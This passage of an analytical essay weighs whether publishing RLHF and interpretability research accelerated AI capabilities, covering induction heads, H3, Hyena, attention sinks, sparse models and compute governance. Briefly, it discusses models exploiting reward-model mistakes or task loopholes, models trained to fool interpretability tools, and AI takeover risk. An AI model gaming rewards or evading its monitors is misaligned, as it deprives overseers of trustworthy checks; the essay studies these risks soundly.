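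Their disagreement narrowed once they compared totals. Habryka defined AI investment broadly and put it at $200 billion to $500 billion for 2023, so a $10 billion increase was 2 to 5 percent. Christiano agreed this was plausible and guessed that such an increase would bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer. He put the full effect of releasing ChatGPT at one to four weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because he thought the new money would go more directly towards advanced AI and that a race might make things worse.

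These guesses depend heavily on total investment. Another commenter thought the major companies would invest more like $50 billion that year. An extra $10 billion would then be 20 percent of the total, and at Christiano's rate it would bring advanced AI about two months closer.

The estimates also measure different things. Christiano's estimate of a few days is for one person's work, while the estimates in weeks are for a product launch. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, which by his figures is at least four to eight weeks. Estimating the effect of safety researchers publishing RLHF would also require subtracting the effect it would have had if other people had developed it later. Neither Christiano nor Habryka did that calculation.

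### Effects that add up to more than the total

Christiano had a more general objection to the $10 billion claim. One could make a similar claim for the existence of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it, Google's early decision not to scale up its language models, the surprising success of the transformer design, and many other causes. He thought these claims would add up to far more than the total variation in AI investment to be explained.

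But counterfactual impacts can add up to more than the total even when each is measured correctly. A commenter gave the example of two founders who would each have given up without the other. Each one's counterfactual impact is the whole company, so their impacts add up to two companies. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, recommends a different measure when there are several contributors. A contributor's Shapley value is the average amount they add when they join, taken over every possible order in which the contributors could join. These values always add up to the total, which prevents double counting, as the EA Forum's *Shapley values* entry explains.

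Suppose ChatGPT brought in $10 billion and needed a strong language model, a free chat page and RLHF to succeed. Each then has a counterfactual impact of $10 billion, so together they seem to account for $30 billion. The Shapley value of each, which averages what it adds over every order in which the three could arrive, is $3.3 billion. Now suppose imitation learning would have worked just as well as RLHF. The counterfactual impact of RLHF falls to zero, but its Shapley value is still about $0.8 billion, because in some orders RLHF completes the product before imitation learning arrives.

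For someone deciding whether to publish RLHF, the zero is more useful than the Shapley value. If a perfect substitute is ready, withholding RLHF doesn't delay the chatbot, however much credit RLHF would deserve for it. Shapley values are better suited to dividing credit afterwards. Christiano's objection is therefore a good reason not to add up separate claims, but it can't show that any one of them is wrong.

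He also noticed a flaw in it himself. Independent causes partly cancel out, so their variances (the squares of their typical effects) add up, rather than the effects themselves. If AI investment typically varies by $100 billion, 100 independent causes could each typically move it by $10 billion, since 100 × 10² = 100². Habryka's figure is therefore possible if ChatGPT was one of the 100 or so most important causes. He had estimated that the success or failure of products accounts for $50 billion to $125 billion of the variation, so ChatGPT would need to explain 8 to 20 percent of that. This doesn't seem excessive for what he called by far the biggest AI product of recent years.

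### Large for safety but small for capabilities?

Habryka also accused defenders of RLHF of inconsistency. He wrote that they had told him in earlier conversations that their work mattered because it might well not happen otherwise, but now said somebody else would have done it anyway. Another commenter argued that the safety researchers achieved nothing if others would have developed RLHF, and that their work was harmful because of its capability side effects if others wouldn't have.

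Christiano rejected both halves of the argument. He argued that most research only makes things happen sooner or somewhat differently, which can matter a lot, and that one would still have to weigh any side effects of the work against its benefits.

The two claims can be consistent if, without the 2017 paper, safety research would have been delayed much longer than chatbots. Suppose companies would have developed RLHF in 2022, when they had models worth turning into chatbots, and ChatGPT would have come out six months late. Safety researchers would then have gained five years from the paper and companies only six months. But it is inconsistent to count the paper's benefits as if nobody else would have done the work for a decade, and its harms as if somebody would have done it at once. Anyone who makes both claims should estimate when others would have developed RLHF and use that date for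 both.

The five years may also have been worth less to safety than they seem, because the weak models that made RLHF less useful to companies in those years also limited what safety researchers could do with it. Safety researchers did use RLHF before ChatGPT, for example to study how a language model learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes. But Christiano conceded that most of the work meant to build on RLHF failed with GPT-3 and only began to work later. He had expected methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, to give interesting results with models about a hundred times smaller than they turned out to need. He found the most compelling argument against the importance of the RLHF work to be that safety researchers could have waited for others to develop RLHF and studied something else in the meantime.

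In October 2023, Christiano described the trade-off more bluntly in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*, telling the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that alignment makes AI much more usable and so contributes to every other harm AI can do. He thought the publicity around ChatGPT was probably bad on balance, but much less bad than a general speed-up of AI, because it had also led governments to prepare. He still believed that alignment research reduces the risk of an AI takeover enough to justify the acceleration. He had expected RLHF to happen at some point, so he saw his own contribution as "mostly a case of acceleration".

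### RLHF in later models

Developments since 2023 count against Christiano's claim that imitation works nearly as well as RLHF. Lambert recalls that even after ChatGPT, which used RLHF, many companies doubted that they needed it, and a popular slogan was that training on example answers was enough. He thinks the companies that adopted RLHF early came out ahead, and that researchers later found repeatedly that it was hard to do without. Lambert has built his career on RLHF, so he may be inclined to rate it highly. Still, the doubts he describes make it less likely that every company would have quickly developed RLHF on its own.

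Simpler methods did appear. Direct preference optimisation, published in May 2023, trains a language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. Nobody released an influential model trained this way until that autumn, partly because developers first had to find a suitable training setting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, covers this method and several variants alongside training on feedback from AI systems. These methods replace the reward model or the human judges, but they still teach a model which of two answers is better. Because they came after RLHF, they are weak evidence of what companies would have used if nobody had published it.

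The largest recent gains have come from reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check, which was the main method behind DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek used learned preferences only in the last stage, to refine the model. All of R1's reinforcement learning took about 5 percent of the computing power, but Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share has grown quickly since. Moonshot's Kimi K3 combines nine specialist models, following a type of training recipe in which each specialist gets extensive reinforcement learning.

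Lambert expects people to see RLHF as what led companies to invest in these methods, which reuse much of its software and many of its ideas. If he is right, the 2023 estimates of days or weeks left out what may be RLHF's largest effect on capabilities. But a program that checks a proof or runs code needs no human preferences, and DeepMind had used reinforcement learning to teach systems to play video games before the 2017 paper. Companies could have gone from there to reasoning models without RLHF, though perhaps later, and nobody has estimated how much later.

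## What has interpretability research done for AI capabilities?

No interpretability finding has affected the AI business as visibly as RLHF did. The best-known candidate for a finding that advanced capabilities is the induction head, a small mechanism inside transformers that researchers at Anthropic described in 2021. Other researchers soon used it to design more efficient language models, and some of their ideas are now part of very large ones. The two arguments about publishing depend on whether such work made models more capable and whether it made them easier to understand, and it could easily do one without the other.

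### How an induction head works

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. Its attention layers pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each layer has several parallel attention heads, and each head gives every earlier token a weight that sets how much information the head takes from that token.

Suppose the text so far is "Ms Okafor called. Ms", and each word is one token. The obvious next word is "Okafor", and two attention heads in different layers are enough to produce it.

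1. A head in an earlier layer copies information from each token to the one after it. The position of "Okafor" now also holds the information that "Ms" came just before.
2. A head in a later layer compares the current token, "Ms", with this copied information. The match is at "Okafor", so that position receives a high weight.
3. The later head copies "Okafor" forward, which makes it more probable as the next token.

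The later head is called the induction head. The procedure works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, a model's ability to use earlier text to better predict later text. They followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. Switching them off in small models removed much of that ability, but the evidence for large models was mainly correlational.

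Later experiments support the causal claim for somewhat larger models. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) found that removing the induction heads from models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters left their predictions of artificial sequences no better than chance, while removing the same number of other heads made little difference. A model with 3 billion parameters did much worse without its induction heads but still beat chance. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) made the theory more exact by showing that, in a simplified transformer, the training time needed to form an induction head grows with the square of the text's length.

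### H3 and Hyena

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. For a text of n tokens, the computation grows as n², so doubling the length quadruples it. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a summary of fixed size and updating it at each token. The computation needed to train them grows only as n log n, but in 2022 they were clearly worse than transformers at language.

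To find out why state space models were worse than attention at language modeling, Fu, Dao and colleagues (*Hungry Hungry Hippos*, 2022) tested small models on two artificial tasks related to induction heads. In the first, the model had to recall which token had followed a special marker earlier in the sequence. In the second, associative recall, it was given pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then "a", and had to answer "2". Models with attention solved both tasks, but two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces, did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models could not reliably remember what came after a particular event or compare tokens across the text.

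They built a new layer, H3, to do both. One component holds the last few tokens, shifting them by one place at each step. Another stores information for the rest of the text. In the example, the first component holds the "a" that came just before "2", and a multiplication then stores "2" in the second component. When "a" appears again, a second multiplication retrieves "2".

Fu and colleagues then trained models of about 125 million parameters on ordinary web text. They measured perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better.

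| Model | Marker task, % correct | Associative recall, % correct | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 | (all layers use attention) |

H3 closed most of the perplexity gap between state space models and the transformer, and with two attention layers it beat the transformer by one point. But Gated State Spaces, which had failed the artificial tasks, did almost as well with two attention layers. In these hybrids, the design based on induction heads improved perplexity by only 0.2 over Gated State Spaces. The hybrid comparison matters because nearly all the large models that later used state space layers are hybrids.

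Fu and colleagues trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and a 1.3-billion-parameter hybrid generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of the same size. Training them also depended on a new algorithm for graphics chips that was unrelated to induction heads.

*Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023) generalised H3. Its Hyena layer alternates between a long convolution, which adds up all earlier tokens with weights that depend on how far back each one is, and a multiplication that adjusts the result according to the text itself. For a text of n tokens, the fast Fourier transform keeps the work proportional to n log n, whereas attention's work grows as n². At 65,536 tokens, n log₂ n is about 4,000 times smaller than n², but the measured speed-up over the best attention program was 100 times, because the chips run attention more efficiently. Hyena was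 slower than attention for texts below about 4,000 tokens.

Poli and colleagues made the recall tasks much harder. On sequences of 131,000 tokens, Hyena's accuracy was 97.2 percent and H3's was 0.6 percent. On ordinary text, at a length of 2,000 tokens, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters matched a transformer while using about 20 percent less training computation. The saving was almost zero for a smaller pair of models.

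The rankings on the artificial tasks agreed with the rankings on real text, so designers could test an idea with little compute before training a full language model. That may have been the most useful thing they took from interpretability. They might have come up with such tests without it, though, since Fu and colleagues took associative recall from a 2016 paper on neural network memory that predates transformers.

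### Did the advance last?

H3 worried some AI safety researchers, and Lawrence Chan later recalled that their concern helped prompt his post with Hobbhahn about whether to publish. But in 2023 Chan thought H3 should change few people's minds. Researchers had also credited earlier interpretability work with capability advances, but as far as Chan knew, none of those advances had contributed to the best models or had lasted as models grew. He cited the "bitter lesson", computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that simple methods using more computing power tend to beat those with built-in human knowledge. The few additions to neural networks that had lasted included attention and better ways of encoding a token's position.

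Chan also pointed out that such a record is weak evidence, since few ideas of any origin last. Suppose 2 percent of new design ideas do. If ideas from interpretability lasted at the same rate, there would be an 82 percent chance that none of ten would last. Even if they were five times as likely to last, that chance would still be 35 percent.

The record has since changed, most clearly in genetics. *Systems and Algorithms for Convolutional Multi-Hybrid Language Models at Scale* (Ku, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes StripedHyena 2, which combines short, medium and long Hyena layers with a few attention layers. Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9 trillion tokens, uses this design. StripedHyena 2 trained 1.2 to 2.9 times as fast as a transformer. At 7 billion parameters, its perplexity on DNA was 2.83, compared with 3.09 for an attention-only design. Hyena suits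 DNA well because DNA sequences are very long and each token is a single letter. Ku and colleagues acknowledged that hybrids had struggled to replace transformers as the standard for language.

Several large language models now use hybrids, which developed from H3 by two routes. One is through Mamba, a state space model in which the current token determines what the model stores and forgets. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) based this feature on artificial tasks, including the induction head task, and built the model's layer by combining H3's design with a standard part of the transformer. Dao had also worked on H3. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes a family of language models built mostly from layers of Mamba's successor, Mamba-2, with only a few attention layers. Nvidia kept this combination for its larger *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

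The other line leads to Moonshot's Kimi models through the short convolution, an operation that takes little compute. Raschka explains that the Kimi version multiplies the values at the current token and the three before it by learned weights and adds them up. *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) included a short convolution in an earlier design, DeltaNet, and described it as a generalisation of H3's shifting component. One version of DeltaNet also kept two attention layers in the same places as the H3 hybrid. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) presented Moonshot's Kimi Delta Attention, which refines a later version of DeltaNet, as a replacement for most ordinary attention.

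Like the first head in the "Ms Okafor" example, the short convolution brings information from the previous token to the current one. *Phase Space Attention* (2026) notes that earlier research showed that adding a short convolution lets a single attention layer perform associative recall. Without the convolution, the mechanism needs two layers.

Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes Kimi K3 as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear with 2.8 trillion parameters. It uses Kimi Delta Attention in 69 of its 93 layers, and K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in December 2026, keeps all 69. *SpectralShift* (2026) lists MiniMax-01 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 among other models that replace some of their attention layers with more efficient ones. So Chan's judgement no longer holds if it means that nothing inspired by interpretability is used in large models.

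It is much less clear how much of the credit belongs to interpretability. In September 2021, before Anthropic's researchers had named the induction head, a Google team published Primer, a transformer with short convolutions in the same three places as Kimi Linear's. An automated search had found the design by trying many changes and keeping those that worked. The *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes another search, which led Liquid AI to combine short convolutions with a few attention layers. That search is weaker evidence of independent discovery, because two of Hyena's designers had worked with the company. Primer alone suggests that withholding the research on induction heads would not have kept short convolutions from AI companies, although it might have delayed their use in state space models and similar designs.

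Other improvements came from ordinary experiments. For example, Kimi Delta Attention controls forgetting more finely than its predecessor, and in tests for *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), this change raised mathematics scores by about 2 to 6 percentage points. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, but that figure combines every change to the design, training and data, and nobody has measured how much of it is due to H3. It is also unclear whether any of this reached the strongest models, because K3 trailed the best proprietary models, whose makers keep their designs private.

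These designs did little to make models easier to understand. An attention head produces a visible set of weights for the earlier tokens, which gives researchers a partial guide to where information came from. A state space layer instead compresses the earlier tokens into one state, though researchers can still study it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (Sharma, Atkinson and Bau, 2024) adapted several methods developed for transformers and found that Mamba recalls facts in a broadly similar way. But researchers had to redo the work for a new design to reach roughly the understanding they already had of transformers.

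### Attention sinks

At each position, an attention head's weights must add up to 1, so even when the head has nothing useful to collect, the weight has to go somewhere. In many transformers, most of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) called such a token an attention sink in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*.

"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" describes a way for models to process endless text without running out of memory. The obvious method, keeping only the most recent tokens, drove the perplexity of Meta's Llama 2 above 5,000 when 1,024 tokens were kept. Keeping the first four tokens and the latest 1,020 brought it down to 5.4. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.6, so their meaning hardly mattered. The method kept models stable over 4 million tokens, though they still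 couldn't use the text they had dropped.

Developers have since changed attention so that heads don't need a sink. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, add a learned number to each head's attention calculation, so the head can give every token almost no weight. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2025) placed a gate after each head that can reduce its output to nearly nothing. The average share of attention going to the first token fell from 46.7 to 4.8 percent, and the models trained more stably and scored better. Alibaba adopted the gate in Qwen3-Next, and Kimi K3 has gates on its full attention layers.

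Models without attention sinks should be slightly easier to interpret, since a large attention weight is more likely to show that a token matters. Similarly, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) found that image models were storing information about the whole image in uninformative background patches. Giving a model a few spare tokens for this purpose improved its results on some tasks and made its attention maps much cleaner. In both cases capability and interpretability improved together, but cleaner attention maps are still far from explaining what a model is doing.

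The research on attention sinks didn't come out of safety research either. Xiao and colleagues wanted to make text generation more efficient, and Qiu and colleagues chose their gate after comparing about 30 variants. Their analysis of sinks helped explain why the gate worked.

In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford professor who works on interpretability, nevertheless counts the study of attention sinks among the field's successes. He also credits research on induction heads with improving the models H3 and BASED. His oldest example is from 2013, when Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus made pictures of what an image classifier had learned, saw flaws in its early layers, and changed those layers to get a better classifier. Potts also rejects the bitter lesson as an objection, arguing that careful study of how transformers represent position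 led to encodings that work for very long texts, and that scaling up the old ones would not have been enough.

Potts defines interpretability broadly enough to include informal analysis by engineers who are trying to improve a model. Under that definition, interpretability contributed to nearly every important advance in AI. This may be a fair defence of the field, but it is little help in deciding whether safety researchers should withhold their own results, since companies do this kind of analysis themselves. Potts was also writing partly to win over sceptical colleagues. He was much less positive about what interpretability had done for safety, and in August 2025 he could not point to a single success story.

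### Models built to be readable

Some researchers have tried to build models that are readable from the start, which usually makes them perform worse or need more computation. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) changed the function that determines how strongly each neuron responds. Their function, SoLU, multiplies each neuron's value by its share of the layer's total, weighted strongly towards the largest values. If four neurons have the values 4, 1, 4 and 1, SoLU turns them into about 1.9, 0.02, 1.9 and 0.02. Weak responses almost vanish, which discourages the network from spreading a feature over many neurons.

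SoLU alone made a model perform like one 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra step that rescales the values recovered nearly all the lost performance, and in blind tests the share of neurons that people could readily interpret rose from 35 to 60 percent. But the rescaling may have let the network store some features in tiny values and then enlarge them. Elhage and colleagues warned that SoLU might make some features clearer while hiding others even more deeply.

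OpenAI published a more radical design in November 2025. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models in which nearly all the weights connecting neurons were zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. They then removed everything a model did not need for a particular task. At the same level of performance, the remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models.

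One task was to close quoted text in a computer program with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head then copies the type of mark to the end of the text. A person can follow the whole calculation, which is rarely possible in an ordinary language model.

The sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so a training run that normally costs $10 million would cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Gao and colleagues also had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and readability, so the extra computing power needed may fall. The method may also help to explain ordinary models.

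These results support Stephen Casper's point that more readable models often perform worse. A safety researcher has little reason to fear that publishing the sparse method would speed up AI progress. But sparse designs also give little support to the path argument, because no company would choose them for its most capable models at anything like their present cost.

### Using interpretability in training

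Since 2025, researchers have increasingly used interpretability tools to change models during training as well as to study them afterwards. In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025) compared a model's activations when it was showing a trait, such as flattery, with its activations when it was not. The difference gave them a direction associated with the trait, which they added to the model's activations while training it on flawed data. Because the added direction already pushed the model towards the trait, training did less to strengthen it. When they removed the direction after training, the model showed less of the trait and had lost little general ability.

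*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* (Casademunt, Juang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that removes, during training, the directions that represent unwanted concepts inside a model. One test used narrow training data that can make a model give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The method cut such answers by a factor of ten, and the model still learned its intended task.

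Reducing false statements has more obvious commercial value, since an assistant that makes fewer things up is easier to sell. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire read signs of uncertainty from inside Google's Gemma 3 model. They used these readings as rewards in reinforcement learning to train the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims, and also used them to guide its answers after training. The whole system made 58 percent fewer false statements, and its scores on standard tests stayed about the same. By Hendrycks and Mazeika's standard, this looks more like better calibration than a general capability advance.

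All three experiments used fairly small models, and none showed a broad increase in ability. Training a model against an interpretability tool might also teach it to get good readings from the tool without behaving better, which would make the tool less reliable for later checks.

### Is the effect small only because the tools are weak?

Hobbhahn and Chan suspected that interpretability has done little for capabilities only because its tools are poor. If they are right, publishing could become much riskier as the tools improve.

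The tools are still weak in at least one important respect, which is helping to predict what a model will do. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents a record of a model's behaviour and asked them to judge whether a particular change to the prompt would alter that behaviour. In one case, a model made a programming mistake because some names in the code were misleading, so changing the names should have prevented it. Some agents could also use one of three tools that read the model's internal values, but they predicted no better than agents that had only the written record.

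The tools usually detected both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, but almost never showed a causal link between them. Karvonen and colleagues point out that most of the behaviours were simple and that the tools may be more useful for complicated ones, such as deception. They had more success without examining the models' internals. They trained models on the results of thousands of such experiments, and those models became clearly better at predicting their own behaviour.

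Poor tools are only part of the explanation. Anthropic's researchers found induction heads in models with only two layers, using methods that were primitive by current standards, and H3 followed nine months after Olsson and colleagues' paper. Later tools for reading a model's internal values are far more sophisticated, but none has led to a similarly well-known change in how companies build models. An induction head is a procedure, so engineers could look for a way to carry it out with less compute, whereas knowing that a model represents uncertainty, for example, doesn't suggest a more efficient layer.

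Capability researchers can also improve models without understanding them, by training two versions and seeing which does better. The search behind Primer did this automatically. Because they already have many ways to improve models, interpretability may add little. Safety researchers often lack such a simple test, so better interpretability could become valuable for safety well before it contributes much to capabilities. The main exceptions would be discoveries of procedures that engineers can copy with less effort than trial and error takes, and advances that overcome a limitation trial and error has not. A breakthrough on superposition could be of either kind.

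Interpretability research can influence capabilities work in ways that publications don't show. Engineers who have read about induction heads may make better guesses about what to try next without citing that research, and companies can use interpretability to find faults in a training run without telling anyone. The published cases therefore probably understate what interpretability has done for capabilities, and nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

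## Is progress through understanding safer than progress through scale?

The designs that grew out of research on induction heads made some language models more efficient, but not much easier to understand. The argument from the path, which treats capability gained through understanding as safer than capability gained through scale, requires discoveries that do both. Soares acknowledged in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* that sharing insights might bring powerful AI closer and still improve the odds of surviving it, but he suspected that this doesn't happen in real life.

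### Do the models stay readable?

Hobbhahn and Chan added a caveat when they put the argument forward: if a breakthrough on superposition made transformers both cheaper and more readable, they expected other developers to quickly combine or modify the new designs by trial and error, and to lose readability in the process. A company has an obvious reason to keep an opaque change that cuts its training costs by 10 percent, but much less reason to keep a model readable unless its customers, regulators or engineers insist. The losses could also add up. If each change made researchers lose a tenth of what they could still follow, ten changes would leave them with about 35 percent of what they could follow at the start.

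A commenter under Soares's post said that capability advances based on interpretability ought to be interpretable themselves. This is plausible for the advance itself, but less so for the trained model. Engineers can know exactly why a change saves computing power without knowing what a model trained with it has learned. Packing features more tightly, as Liu and colleagues proposed, would even make neurons harder to interpret.

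1a3orn gave a better reply in a comment under the same post, because it concerns tools rather than designs. 1a3orn thought people underestimate the drawbacks of secrecy when they imagine interpretability as a theoretical problem that one big insight will solve. Cars, guns and the programming library PyTorch all became good through thousands of small changes by people who used them. A free interpretability package could improve in the same way if everyone who trains models used it. Its contributors could update it whenever designs changed, so keeping models readable would no longer depend on developers sticking to one design. But the contributors would need to know the new designs, and the companies with the strongest models keep theirs private.

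Another commenter objected that people still won't understand a powerful AI built out of more understandable components. Amodei's April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* suggests how much remained to be understood. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in one of its medium-sized models, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3 percent of them. Researchers also need to know how features work together, and 30 million features form about 450 trillion pairs. When a model names the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which then helps activate one for Austin. Anthropic's researchers had traced only a small number of such circuits by hand, and Amodei expected a model to contain millions.

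People may not need to understand a whole model to make it safer. Anthropic had one team secretly give a model a fault, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in its task, and asked other teams to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is encouraging, but the teams knew there was a fault to find, while someone inspecting a new model has to look for faults that nobody planted, without knowing whether there are any.

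A discovery about components can therefore support the argument from the path if it helps people check a finished model for something dangerous, such as deception. A layer that only makes the model cheaper doesn't do this, even if engineers understand it perfectly.

### Does insight replace scale or add to it?

The argument also depends on the new insight replacing some of the capability that would have come from scale. If developers use the insight and keep scaling as before, they gain capability from both.

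Amodei's *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025) illustrates the difference. Suppose a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20 percent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40 percent, and a $100 million model solves 60 percent. A company planning to spend $10 million then learns of an insight that makes training ten times as efficient.

| What the company does | Training cost | Tasks solved |
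|---|---|---|
| Trains without the insight | $10 million | 40% |
| Saves the gain | $1 million | 40% |
| Spends the gain on a larger model | $10 million | 60% |
| Also raises its budget, since training now buys more | $50 million | 74% |

The company can use the insight to offer people a smaller model with the same abilities, trained with a tenth of the computing power, or it can keep its spending the same and offer them a model that would otherwise have cost $100 million.

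Amodei expects companies to spend what they save through efficiency. He writes that the leading ones regularly find efficiency gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 times, and very occasionally 10 times. He says they put all of the savings into smarter models, which are worth so much that only the companies' budgets limit their spending. He heads one of these companies, so he is in a good position to know, but he was also defending limits on chip exports to China just after DeepSeek had shown how much it could do with fewer chips. The claim that efficiency never makes chips less important supports his case for those limits.

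The history of spending supports him. According to Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less*, spending on computing power for AI rose more than a thousandfold while better methods were rapidly cutting the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. So large efficiency gains haven't been enough to make companies spend less, though they may not have caused the rise, since investors had other reasons to be excited about AI.

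Some insights are also worth more to developers who scale up. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that efficiency gains depend on scale, so the developers with the most computing power have gained far more from better methods than small ones have. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes one of that paper's comparisons, between transformers and an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10^15 operations, and 26 times as efficient with 30 times more computing power. These training runs were tiny by current standards, and Epoch AI is wary of extending the pattern to large ones. If the pattern holds for them, a company that adopts such an insight has even more reason to scale.

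Efficiency would start to replace scale if extra capability stopped being valuable. Epoch AI gives the example of ordinary computing, where spending on computers grew from a negligible share of the economy in 1959 to about 1 percent in 2000 and then shrank, even though computers kept getting cheaper and better. Something similar could happen to chatbots once nearly everyone has a good one, but it is much less likely while companies hope to build AI that can do most human jobs.

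An insight might also replace trial and error without replacing scale. One commenter under Soares's post had heard it suggested that researchers may turn to interpretability for ideas as larger models make trying out changes more expensive. The field would then use as many chips as before but know more about why its methods work. A commenter under Hobbhahn and Chan's post was more pessimistic, and thought that interpretability gives people some slack, which capability researchers use up by building a larger or more complicated network, until nobody understands the new one either.

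Even if companies spend the whole gain, the argument from the path can still hold, because it compares systems with the same capability. In the example, these are the $10 million model that solves 60 percent of the tasks and the $100 million model that somebody would eventually have built without the insight. The cheaper model may be easier to inspect. It also exists sooner, by less than a year on a rough calculation. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, report that the computing power used to train the largest models had doubled about every six months since 2010, or quadrupled each year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined growth is a factor of 12 a year, and a tenfold gain is worth about 11 months of ordinary progress. If efficiency instead improves tenfold each year, which is Epoch AI's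 more recent best guess, the same gain is worth seven or eight months. Any claw-back would reduce these figures.

### Is better understanding worth the lost time?

1a3orn's preference for faster progress with readable models came from comparing two worlds five years in the future. In one, capabilities are six months ahead and everyone has good interpretability tools. In the other, capabilities are six months behind and the tools don't exist. 1a3orn admitted that it might be wrong to think of interpretability mainly as building tools. (The two worlds are six months apart if the delay is measured from the first world, and a year apart if both are measured from the present course.)

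A researcher with one paper doesn't face that choice, though many people would probably agree with 1a3orn about it. If the researcher withholds the paper, other people will still build tools, but the tools may be worse or come later. The decision depends on how much the paper would help those people compared with how much it would speed up AI.

Amodei described a race between interpretability and model intelligence. In April 2025 he was willing to bet heavily that within five to ten years interpretability would reliably diagnose problems in models, but he worried that AI as capable as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He thought one or two extra years could decide whether the tools worked in time.

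If interpretability is in such a race, a paper that brings powerful AI six months closer also gives interpretability researchers six months less to work. If the paper saves them a year of work, their tools will be six months more advanced when powerful AI arrives than if the paper had stayed private. If it saves them only three months, the tools will be three months less advanced, even though the paper was about interpretability. In both cases, everyone else preparing for powerful AI, including the people writing laws and securing data centres, loses six months. So the saving has to exceed six months by enough to make up for their loss as well.

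If Bushnaq is right about the science, such a large saving is unlikely. He doubts that the theory of neural networks divides into one branch about making AI powerful and another about directing it, just as quantum mechanics didn't divide into a branch for bombs and a branch for reactors. He expects a deeper understanding of networks to help with both, roughly in proportion. Some insights may help one a little more than the other, but he thinks researchers would often learn which only years after publication. He also suspects that directing a powerful AI is harder than creating one. If so, the argument from the path has a problem, because a half-finished theory might let people build a much stronger model before they know how to control it.

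One reply is that the same help matters more to a small field. A commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post argued that publishing is very good for relative progress because so few people work on interpretability and so many work on capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a paper saves each field 100 person-years of work. A field of 200 safety researchers gains six months, while a field of 10,000 capability researchers gains less than four days.

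This works for papers that save people a fixed amount of work, but not for a paper that makes every training run ten times as efficient. The benefit then grows with the number and size of the runs, and the companies have far more of them. Bushnaq worries mainly about deep insights, which are more likely to have this kind of effect.

His claim that researchers can't tell in advance whether an insight will help safety or capabilities more seems too strong for much ordinary work. A method for detecting when a model is lying probably helps safety more than a more efficient attention layer does. The claim is more convincing for fundamental discoveries, such as a full theory of superposition. Nanda thought understanding superposition was important enough to justify the side effects on capabilities, so people can agree that such a discovery would advance both fields and still disagree about publishing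 it.

### Would relying on scale be worse?

The argument from the path treats scale as the more dangerous route. But governments can see and control scale much better than they can control ideas.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why governments can regulate computing power. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which is hard to hide. Chips are physical objects, so a government can stop someone from getting them. It can also measure and verify how much computing power a developer has. Only a few companies can carry out some of the steps needed to make advanced chips. None of this is true of an algorithm, which anyone can copy for free once it is public.

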